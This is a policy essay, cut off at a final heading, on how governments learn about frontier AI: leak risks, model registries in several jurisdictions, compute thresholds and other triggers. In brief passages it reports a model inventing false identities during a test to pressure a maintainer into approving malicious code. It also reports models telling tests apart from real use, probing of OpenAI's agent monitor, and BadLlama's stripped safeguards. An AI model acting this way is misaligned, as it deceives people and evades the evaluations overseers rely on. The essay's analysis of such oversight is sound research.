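One objection to telling governments more is that they may not keep the information safe. Every office that holds a copy is another target for thieves, and officials sometimes leave for jobs in the industry. In the summer of 2026 Matt Clifford, chair of ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, accepted a role at Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the science minister, described the safeguards that officials agreed, including rules to stop Clifford from using what he learned at ARIA to help Anthropic. Clifford decided to resign within days of the public announcement. McDonald reported no leak, but Anthropic's competitors would have had reason to be careful about what they told the agency.

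Attackers also target outside evaluators such as METR, which reports two security incidents from 2026 in *Updates*, a list of its publications. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit what officials receive but a weak reason to tell them nothing. A government does not need the training recipe to know whether a laboratory's progress has doubled. Officials could also read the most sensitive pages at the company's offices without taking copies, much as METR's staff work inside Anthropic. Some secrets also become less dangerous with time. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks probing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Their findings, published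 in October 2026, describe the system as it was up to 21 July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected systems in use, although METR has not verified this. The delay gave OpenAI time to make repairs before potential attackers could read about the flaws.

### The burden on companies

Companies can also object to the work involved. METR spent about 28 person-weeks on its work at Anthropic, and Anthropic's staff had to sit for interviews, find the data and decide what to redact. That is a small burden for a company of Anthropic's size, and the company already collected much of the information for its own use. Start-ups have lighter duties under SB 53 and would not have to send the state summaries of their internal use.

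The objection is stronger if many governments ask for similar reports in different formats. OpenAI has so far used one document for both California and the EU. If ten or twenty countries each had their own form, filling them in would take up the time of the same few specialists who also have to test the models. Governments could reduce this work by accepting one another's forms, but they would have to agree on the contents first.

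### Reports that officials cannot read

A government may fail to understand even a full and honest report. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October, according to Brinsa. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about two. An official who received only the polls might conclude that progress had sped up twelvefold. Even the specialists at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read much of the redacted evidence.

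Some governments have access to people with the necessary skills. METR works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. The British institute can also run its own tests, so it depends less on companies' reports. Anthropic disclosed that during one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

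Most governments have no such institute, and the objection is largely right for them. California sends its summaries to an office that mainly plans for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, and SB 53 does not give that office a laboratory for testing models. Even there, a report that nobody can evaluate when it arrives has some use. If a model later causes harm, investigators can learn from the summary what the company knew and when, and the company writes it knowing this.

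## How registering a model with the state works

Officials can request reports only from developers they know about, and a register gives them a list of those developers. The simplest register holds little more than company names and telephone numbers, while the most ambitious would include a technical file on every powerful model. A register's usefulness to officials depends on what developers register, when they register it, what information they provide, who can read it, and what happens if they fail to register.

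Suppose a laboratory carries out three large training runs. It abandons one, keeps the model from another for its own research, and sells the model from the third. A register of companies would have one entry for the laboratory, and a register of released models would have one entry for the model it sold. Only a register of training runs would show all three, provided the laboratory had to file before each run began.

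### Proposals for a national registry

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023) proposed that governments register every model at least slightly more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, without handing over the model or the data. In the United States, the office could belong to the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. A developer that deceived the office would at least lose its registration.

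The proposal would make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so its main sanction would fall on customers as well as developers. A hospital buying access to a model, for example, would ask the supplier for proof of registration, so buyers would do checking that a small registration office could not do alone.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, proposes detailed registration rules. Developers would register any model that exceeded a threshold for training compute, training data or size, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on data from dangerous fields such as biological weapons. They would do so before giving the public access, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year.

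An entry would give the developer's legal identity, the training compute to within 10%, the amount of training data to within 5%, the model's design, its security, its test results, and whether anyone can download the weights. The design description should be detailed enough for an expert to tell the model from similar ones, but not to copy it. Developers would list the types of training data but not the sources, because McKernon and colleagues expected strong resistance to disclosing sources. Only approved officials could read the entries, although anyone could look up whether a model was registered. A developer that failed to register would pay a share of its annual turnover, and businesses would have to avoid its models.

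A register also needs a rule for new versions. GPT-3 began as a group of eight similar models and grew to at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a whole family of models together and file a full new entry only when a version exceeded the family's best by about 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous ability. To discourage developers from putting all their models into one family, every member would have to meet the requirements that applied to the most capable one.

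### The argument for visibility

Hadfield and colleagues argue that policymakers know only what companies choose to disclose, and that private executives should not be the only people who understand such consequential technology. Officials who want to enforce export controls or the ban on biological weapons need to know who is building models that could help someone break those laws. With a contact at each company, they could also raise problems before heavier regulation was needed. McKernon and colleagues add that governments would have to train staff to run the register, and that these staff could then advise on policy. They oppose outsourcing the work, citing the role of credit-rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis.

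Officials already know the names of the largest AI companies, so the case for a register depends on what else they would learn from it. They know much less about unannounced models, and they would not learn about those from a register that developers join only at release. OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the 2024 proposal would probably not have required it to register them by then.

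McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can cause harm before release, but they chose release as the registration deadline because earlier entries would be less accurate, companies would have to register many models that never reach the public, and following models through development would take far more government capacity. A short notice before training and a full entry before release would address most of these concerns. The notice would need only a name, a location and the planned compute. American drug companies already register new drugs before clinical trials, and pesticide makers register before manufacturing begins.

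Hadfield and colleagues also expect a register to expose bad actors, because people who evade such a light requirement invite suspicion. But a register lists only those who have complied. Customers who ask for proof of registration would help to expose a company selling an unregistered model, but not an undeclared project with no customers.

### The schemes that governments have adopted

The European Union has required developers to notify the AI Office of models with systemic risk since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 52* requires notice within two weeks after a model meets the criterion of high-impact capabilities or the developer knows that it will. The law presumes that a model meets this criterion if its training compute exceeds a certain amount. Developers plan training compute in advance, so notice could come before training ends.

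But the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a plain reading, the duty to notify therefore has the same gap for internal use as the duty to send model reports. The duty to notify is hard to reconcile with the definition, and a company that wanted to delay notifying would rely on the definition.

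The notice has to contain the evidence that the model meets the criterion. A developer can argue that its model is nevertheless harmless, and the Commission decides. Officials can also designate a model that nobody reported. They can learn of such models through the AI Office's whistleblower tool and its reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

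On 24 August 2026 the office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than thirty providers, mainly ones not already in informal contact with it (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company can be fined for a false or incomplete answer as well as for breaking the rules.

The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It does not appear to have announced how many models developers have reported. In September, it declined to tell journalists which model versions were available in the EU. The EU also plans a separate database of high-risk systems, such as software used in education or policing, which classifies systems by their use.

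**The United States.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models above a compute threshold to the federal government. They had to describe current and planned training, how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of simulated attacks on the model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports would burden companies without adding much information about safety. They knew of no model above the threshold at the time.

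President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which he could do without Congress because it was an executive order. The order was the only one of these government schemes that clearly required developers to report training plans, which a government needs to prepare for a model before it exists.

**China.** Chinese providers face two filing requirements. Under rules announced in 2021 and later extended, providers of algorithms that generate content or could influence public opinion must report their name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. The Interim Measures of August 2023 require public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to register before release and pass a security assessment. According to Zhang and colleagues, a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual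 rights and is reliable. A recommended standard from 2025 lists 31 categories of risk.

New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing. The statement lists the company's names, offices, major owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model is transferred.

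A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services receives the filings and publishes a list of the companies, without their contacts. The companies share the cost of running the scheme, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The filings list a company's contacts and owners, but not how many models it has. The office can demand further information and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), make rules, so the filings may become more detailed.

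The table compares the two proposals with the four schemes.

| Scheme | What developers enter | When | Information | Who can read it | Failure to register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal of 2023 | Models slightly above GPT-4's level | Before deployment | Size, training methods and data, known abilities | Officials, in confidence | Deploying or using the model is illegal |
| Proposal of 2024 | Models above any of several thresholds | Before public release | Compute, data, design, security, test results | Officials; the public can check whether a model is registered | Fines; businesses may not use the model |
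| European Union | Models with systemic risk | Within two weeks of meeting the criterion or knowing they will | Evidence that the model meets the criterion | Commission; public list, without trade secrets | Fines; Commission can designate the model itself |
| United States, until January 2025 | Models and training above a compute threshold | From the planning of training | Training plans, security, test results | Federal government | Duty no longer exists |
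| China | Algorithms; public generative services | Algorithms within ten days of launch; generative services before release | Provider, field of use, self-assessment; security assessment for generative services | Regulators | Generative services may not open to the public |
| New York, from 2027 | Companies | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | Owners, offices, contacts | State office; public list of companies | $1,000 a day |

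### Filing in China and registration as the scientists meant it

The registration that IDAIS called for in Beijing differs from China's own scheme, which is the most demanding now in force, although Chinese scientists helped to write the IDAIS statements. IDAIS asked for registers that would show governments the most advanced models and give them "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Under China's rules, filing depends on whether a service reaches the public and could influence it. A company would have to file a modest public chatbot, but not the country's most powerful model if it used that model only to design chips.

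The reviews also differ. A model could satisfy much of the content review by giving politically acceptable answers, even if it also helped a novice grow a virus. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security, not catastrophe, although they think regulators could extend the same procedures to more serious dangers. Chinese officials can keep a service from opening, but they do not choose which services to examine based on how powerful the model is.

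The European scheme comes closer to what the scientists requested. It covers models with high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall them. Before issuing an order, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding, so the process may be slow in an emergency. New York's filing covers development and internal operation, which the EU's may not, but it produces a list of companies, which reveals little about their models.

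### China's debate about open-weight models

Published weights cannot be recalled, so Chinese officials and scholars discussed in 2026 whether to review the most capable open-weight models before publication. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a May roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to file basic models with regulators. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and models that bear on national security would normally stay closed.

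Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers would be barred from publishing, including any that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The Commerce Ministry has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. In late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster explained the tiered approach, which is not yet law. On 27 July, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which had ranked first on a leaderboard for front-end coding.

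Strict tiers would have drawbacks for China. Cheung and Wang argue that open publication lets developers abroad improve Chinese models, which helps make up for a shortage of chips. Chinese banks and military units can also run an open model offline, where no foreign supplier can cut them off. But if the government adopted Chen's middle tier, it would review models because of what they can do, at the last point when it could still prevent their spread. That would be much closer to what the scientists asked for in Beijing than the present filing system.

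### Registering copies and derivatives

The Oxford signatories of IDAIS (2023) went further and asked for registration of open-source copies and derivatives above the capability threshold. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to Cheung and Wang. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one official about nine years of full-time work. Many would probably fall below any sensible threshold, but someone would have to decide which ones, and a hobbyist who has altered a model at home has no laboratory to test it for dangerous abilities.

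Officials would also need to decide what counts as a new model. A report in a series from the European Commission (2025) proposes judging modified models by changes in their behaviour. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the Commission's own guidelines give indicative criteria but no exhaustive method.

McKernon and colleagues designed the 20% rule for model families to cover a company's own versions of a model, and it would work badly for copies modified by other people. They cite BadLlama, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 whose safety training researchers removed with a little further training. Such a copy is no larger than the original, takes hardly any extra compute to make and has no new abilities, but it is much more willing to help with an attack. Under the 20% rule, its maker would have to report little more than a name.

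Someone who removes a model's safeguards to misuse it has the least reason to register the modified copy. A register of copies would therefore contain mostly harmless entries from law-abiding people, including outside researchers who examine open models for flaws. Supporters of open models value that scrutiny and argue that openness keeps a few companies from holding too much power.

Governments could more easily register the original model before publication and then place duties on the few organisations through which many copies pass. Platforms that host models could refuse derivatives of unregistered originals, and companies that run large copies for customers could file as users. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the largest Chinese models at a scale that would threaten national security. If that is right, the organisations able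 to do so may be few enough to register. But Zhipu benefits from open publication, and the argument weakens as chips improve and people make smaller versions. This approach would also leave most private copies unregistered, so it would achieve much less than the Oxford signatories wanted.

### Small developers and the fear of licensing

McKernon and colleagues accept that too many reporting duties could slow research and strain small companies. They would set the registration thresholds above existing models, ask mostly for information that developers already have, and let registration in one country count in others. They prefer fines based on turnover because a fixed sum large enough to deter OpenAI could ruin a university team. But any fixed threshold will cover smaller companies as training becomes cheaper, so officials would have to keep adjusting it.

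Governments can also help companies register their models. In July 2024 Beijing opened a centre that advises firms on registering large language models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Launches First Algorithm Registration Center, Strengthening AI and Data Regulation*. A company co-founded by Huawei runs the centre, and because Huawei develops AI itself, competitors might hesitate to confide in the staff.

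Some critics fear that registration will turn into licensing, and some of its supporters say it could. Hadfield and colleagues call it a foundation for licensing where the public later wants that. McKernon and colleagues write that their registry is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licences, limits on access to powerful models and compulsory off-switches among the measures it could make possible. They would leave these out for now because tests and safety practices are too immature for officials to know what to require.

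Some registers already resemble licensing. If officials can remove a model from the register and nobody may lawfully use an unregistered model, as in the proposal of 2023, they can shut a company out of its market without passing another law. A truthful company is safe if officials can remove an entry only because its contents were false, but if they can remove it because they consider the model dangerous, the company in effect needs their continuing permission. New York's statute reads like a licence because it forbids work on a model without a filing, but the section on filing gives the office no power to reject a complete statement. In China, a generative service must pass an assessment before release, so registration already includes permission.

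People who want a government to be able to stop a dangerous model may welcome this drift towards licensing. There is some evidence from the United States that it is not inevitable. The American reporting duty of 2023 lasted less than fifteen months, and the government that ended it did not replace it with a licence.

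## Compute thresholds and the models they catch and miss

Any register or reporting duty needs a rule for which models it covers. The European Union and California both use training compute. The IDAIS scientists who met in Beijing accepted either a compute or a capability threshold and named no figure.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Officials can apply a training compute threshold before a model has any test results or users. As Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a developer can estimate compute before training from the model's design and the amount of data. Developers have good reason to do so, because a leading run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. A government can therefore require precautions from the first day of training, such as protecting the weights against theft.

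Compute is also expensive, so a university group is unlikely to cross a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP by accident. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26, assuming an optimistic price and excluding staff and experiments. A company that cut its compute to avoid the rule would get a weaker model if it kept the same training methods. It could more easily adjust its score on a particular benchmark without much changing what the model can do.

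Outsiders can in principle check a compute figure without seeing the model's design, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long. In practice, governments rely on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical way to verify the numbers or find undisclosed training runs.

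The most important and most disputed reason for using compute thresholds is that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Heim and Koessler rely on this only to pick out models for a closer look, and would then use tests to decide which safeguards each model needs. They compare compute thresholds to the EU's rule that online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they create. The number of users does not show that a platform is harmful, but it helps officials decide which platforms to examine.

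### The figures in law

| Rule | Line | What counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Training before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data | In force |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Computing power used in training | Revoked in January 2025 |
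| South Korea, draft decree | At least 10^26 FLOP | Cumulative training compute | Legal force unclear |

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest training runs would grow from the EU's threshold to California's in about twenty months. California's threshold applies only to models designed for general use, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Commission can change the EU threshold as technology develops. Heim and Koessler think it should, because the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving.

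Sources conflict on whether South Korea's compute threshold is in force. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes a notice in which the science ministry set 10^26 FLOP as the level at which developers would owe safety duties under the country's AI Basic Act. In December 2025 the ministry said it would finalise the implementing decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The Act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* records that the signed text left out the drafted provisions on safety. If so, the figure may have no legal force, and it is safer to call it a proposed threshold unless the decree itself has been checked.

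The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the Korean figure as 10^26 operations per second, a common confusion between a computer's speed and the total number of operations it has performed. No existing computer comes near that speed. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that judges and regulators could also use compute as a rough guide to a system's risk under existing law, where no statute sets a compute threshold.

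### A worked training run

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 20,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. At full speed the cluster would perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the laboratory achieves 35% of that, or 7 × 10^18. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

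The laboratory passes the EU's threshold after about 17 days and ends the run at a little over half of California's. It then uses the same machines for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. California counts this compute too, so the laboratory needs another 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP to reach 10^26, which takes about 75 more days at the same rate. Around day 165 the model becomes a frontier model under Californian law, although the laboratory has not started a new model.

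The result depends heavily on how well the laboratory uses its chips. At 65% utilization instead of 35%, the total would pass 10^26 in the first ninety days alone. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run could calculate a ceiling of about 1.6 × 10^26, but would need the laboratory's logs to tell whether the model crossed California's threshold. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but think the details matter little while the totals grow so fast. That is reasonable for a company far above a threshold, but less so for this laboratory, which is close to one.

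### The argument from compute to danger

The argument for using training compute as a stand-in for danger is that more compute reduces a model's errors in predicting its data, which gives the model greater abilities, which let it do more harm. A fixed threshold also depends on the assumption that models below it are, and will remain, safe enough to ignore.

Researchers have repeatedly measured how prediction errors fall as compute grows, and they call these patterns scaling laws. Each law holds only for a given training method. Prediction errors are a less reliable guide to abilities. Larger models have done worse on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly as errors fall gradually. Abilities are an even less reliable guide to harm, because harm also depends on who wants to attack and how well others can defend themselves. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps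 people repair them as well as exploit them.

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because none of these links is exact. Hooker doubted in a 2024 paper that compute tracks risk well enough to be useful, and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects how lawmakers use thresholds, which is mainly to require reports and tests. This reply works well for harmless models above a threshold, whose developers lose some time on paperwork, but not for dangerous models below one, because no official will ask for the tests that would reveal the danger.

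**Training after the main run.** In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised governments to count only the compute used in the main training run. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to that compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Remeasuring every altered version would also have burdened many small firms. They accepted that later improvements could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but they expected larger models to gain from them too, so the ranking of models would change little.

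The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. California and the EU partly account for this by including later training in their compute totals, but a technique that greatly improves a model with little extra compute barely changes the total.

Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's answers, transfers some of the larger model's ability at much lower cost. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but on a plain reading it does not add the compute that trained the larger model. If one company owns both models, officials will at least know about the larger one. A company that distils a rival's model through the rival's public service may not know how much compute the rival used, and its own total may stay well below the threshold.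 According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Pistillo and Villalobos identified two other ways to stay under a threshold, which are reusing parts of existing models and enlarging existing models.

A model can perform better by using more compute on each question, for example by reasoning at length or trying many solutions. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in this compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. By this rule, the example model, trained with 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would perform like one trained with about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP if it used ten times the usual compute per question. That is well above California's threshold, but the model would still fall below it legally because its training compute would be unchanged.

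Ord's more extreme example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. With 10,000 times the compute per question, it might perform like a model trained with about 10^27 FLOP. Many techniques stop helping long before that, though OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Extra compute per question helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, which include much of mathematics and programming and would often include hacking.

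The extra compute also costs money each time such a model is used. A criminal who copied the weights would have to pay for the compute that makes the model dangerous, so Ord expects open-weight models to matter less if developers rely heavily on this approach. Lawmakers could count compute at the time of use, but then a model's legal status would depend on what each customer did with it. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, and concedes that this complicates the rule. As of September 2026, *Beyond Training* found no threshold regime that imposed a duty based on compute at the time of use.

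**Specialised biology models.** Tools that predict protein structures or design new proteins need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters more. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model had reached it by July 2024, according to an outside estimate. The EU and California rules cover only general-purpose models, so they would not apply to a biology tool even if its developer used 10^26 FLOP.

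Heim and Koessler doubt that any compute threshold suits these tools. Researchers have not established scaling laws for them, and a threshold low enough to include the dangerous ones might also cover many university laboratories. A rule based on what a tool can design, or on the data used to train it, might better separate the dangerous tools from the rest, but someone would first have to test each tool.

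### How able the models below the lines have become

The amount of compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Ord reports that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been falling about fourfold a year. Cheaper chips account for some of that. Based on the chip price trend that Heim and Koessler cite, the number of operations required has been falling nearly threefold a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which may have reached a weapons threshold, took about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, according to an estimate that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, labels speculative.

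If the same trend applied to Claude Opus 4, matching it would have taken about 5 × 10^25 FLOP by May 2026. The laboratory in the worked example could have done this in ninety days and stayed below California's threshold. By the end of 2027, the compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold as well. This extrapolation combines a speculative estimate with a trend measured on a different model, so the dates could easily be wrong by a year or more. If the compute needed fell more slowly, developers would only have to wait longer to reach that level of ability without triggering either law.

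*California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

Outsiders often cannot tell which strong models fall below a compute threshold, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates some of the missing figures from benchmark scores, and its estimates differ from the true values by a factor of 2.2 on average. When it tested the method on Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. These estimates also cannot be used as evidence that compute tracks ability, because the method assumes that it does.

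### How many models will cross each line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of released models above each compute threshold. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go to training released models. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast for the end of each year, with the range they thought 90% likely in brackets.

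| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's list of actual models, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models estimated to be above 10^25 and another 22 that Epoch AI could not confidently rule out. The forecast for the end of that year is consistent with both 33 and 55, but the list is too old to test the forecast for 2026. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4, have a numerical estimate above 10^26.

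Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 for the end of 2026. Both forecasts start from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which omits many smaller ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

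Neither forecast gives the number of models that officials will have to deal with. Some of the models included will never be on sale in Europe or the United States. On the other hand, Epoch AI counts a model and all its fine-tuned variants once, while a law might treat a heavily modified version as a new model. The list that the Commission has to publish would give the number for Europe.

A fixed compute threshold will cover many more models each year. Kumar and Manning warn that this could overload regulators and burden companies whose models are no longer exceptional. Officials could impose fewer requirements on weaker models or raise the threshold. Raising it would reduce the work but also exempt more models whose abilities were worrying when they were new. Improvements in training methods could justify lowering it instead.

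### Triggers based on ability

A capability threshold applies to a model's dangerous abilities. If a model can guide a novice through growing a virus, its developer would owe the same duties whether training took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. *AI risk thresholds*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposed interim thresholds that combine a compute cutoff with abilities such as helping to synthesise dangerous organisms or altering the model's own code.

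*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a worked example of a proposed threshold for automated AI research, set at five times the baseline rate at which the best models improve on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 161. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 in November 2025, 134 days earlier. That gain is equivalent to about 44 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline of roughly 16, so the model did not cross the threshold.

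The result depends on which model is used for comparison. Measured against Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, the rate was 3.29 times the baseline. The proposal excludes comparisons over less than three months, presumably because a short interval exaggerates small differences. It also uses the scores of announced models, and companies choose when to announce them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges that external audits may be needed to observe abilities in time.

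A capability threshold usually cannot be applied before a model is trained, and the tests it relies on can miss abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. If the developer runs the tests, it in effect decides whether the law applies to it. A compute threshold has a similar weakness if companies report their own figures, though compute figures are easier to check than test results.

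### Triggers that move with the frontier

A regulator could instead cover every model within a certain distance of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning consider a threshold at one tenth of the largest run, which officials might reset every three months. They forecast that about 15 new models a year would exceed it from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. Their median forecast is that about 48 new models would exceed the fixed EU threshold in 2028 alone, so a moving threshold would give officials a steadier workload.

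If Grok-3 were the largest run, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model in the worked example would be just above it. Once another company trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and the model in the example would be exempt, although its abilities had not changed. A moving threshold suits officials who worry mainly about unfamiliar abilities, but it suits them badly if they worry about more people gaining abilities that models already have, such as helping to make a virus. Officials would also have to know the size of the largest run, which a company might keep secret.

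Officials could define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading companies, covers models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This would include a model trained cheaply but performing well. The paper acknowledges that any time-based cut-off has problems. Regulators prefer to use compute, revenue or spending partly because the frontier is hard to measure.

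### Triggers based on the company

Dean Ball had called compute thresholds a poor tool for policymakers in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In 2025 he and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, proposed placing duties on large AI developers as companies, identified by a measure such as their spending on AI research. A company above the threshold would have to manage the risks of all its work, including models it never releases. Moving compute from the main training run to reinforcement learning, or from training models to running them, would not exempt it, because the spending would still count. Officials would also deal with a short, fairly stable list of companies.

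California already combines the two approaches, since SB 53 imposes its full duties only on companies above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The example laboratory shows a weakness of the revenue test. Running 20,000 chips for 165 days would cost about $143 million at $1.80 per chip per hour, the price Heim and Koessler assumed for an Nvidia H100, which is about as fast as the chips in the example. Investors could pay that for a start-up with no sales, which would then own what the law counts as a frontier model but owe only the lighter duties.

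A spending test would cover that case if the threshold were low enough, but it would miss a small group that obtained a strong model cheaply by distilling one or altering an open-weight model. Companies also have some freedom in deciding what to record as research spending, and could divide that spending among several firms unless the law counted them together, as SB 53 does with affiliates' revenue. A spending test would also impose duties on a large company whose models were all harmless, and strict safeguards would be hard to justify on the basis of spending alone.

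Lawmakers can use several triggers at once. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, to include the most capable models, and with the number of users, to include the most widely used ones. The EU partly does this, because the Commission can also designate models below 10^25 FLOP and can consider a model's size, training data and number of users. But developers below the threshold have no automatic duty to notify, so officials would have to learn of their models in some other way.

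## Scenarios in which a government's knowledge could prevent harm

Once a rule covers a model, its developer has to report something, and somebody has to use the report before it can prevent any harm. Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, give the general case for reporting. Developers know things about new risks that others don't, and sharing them could help companies manage the risks and help policymakers write better-targeted rules. For a report to a government to stop a particular disaster, six premises have to be true:

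1. The developer has evidence of the danger.
2. The rule covers that developer and that model.
3. The developer reports the evidence truthfully and in time.
4. The recipient understands it.
5. The recipient has the power and the will to act.
6. Acting can still prevent the harm.

The probabilities of the six premises multiply. To use invented figures, if each premise had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all six would hold about 26% of the time (0.8^6). If officials had only a 10% chance of understanding the report, the total would fall to about 3%, and it could not exceed 10% even if every other premise were certain to hold. A government with nobody to read reports therefore gains little from asking for longer ones.

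In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) write that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, but that weapons experts are needed to judge when a new ability creates a concrete danger. They propose a standing forum where developers and outside security experts would make these judgements together.

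### Early warning to defenders

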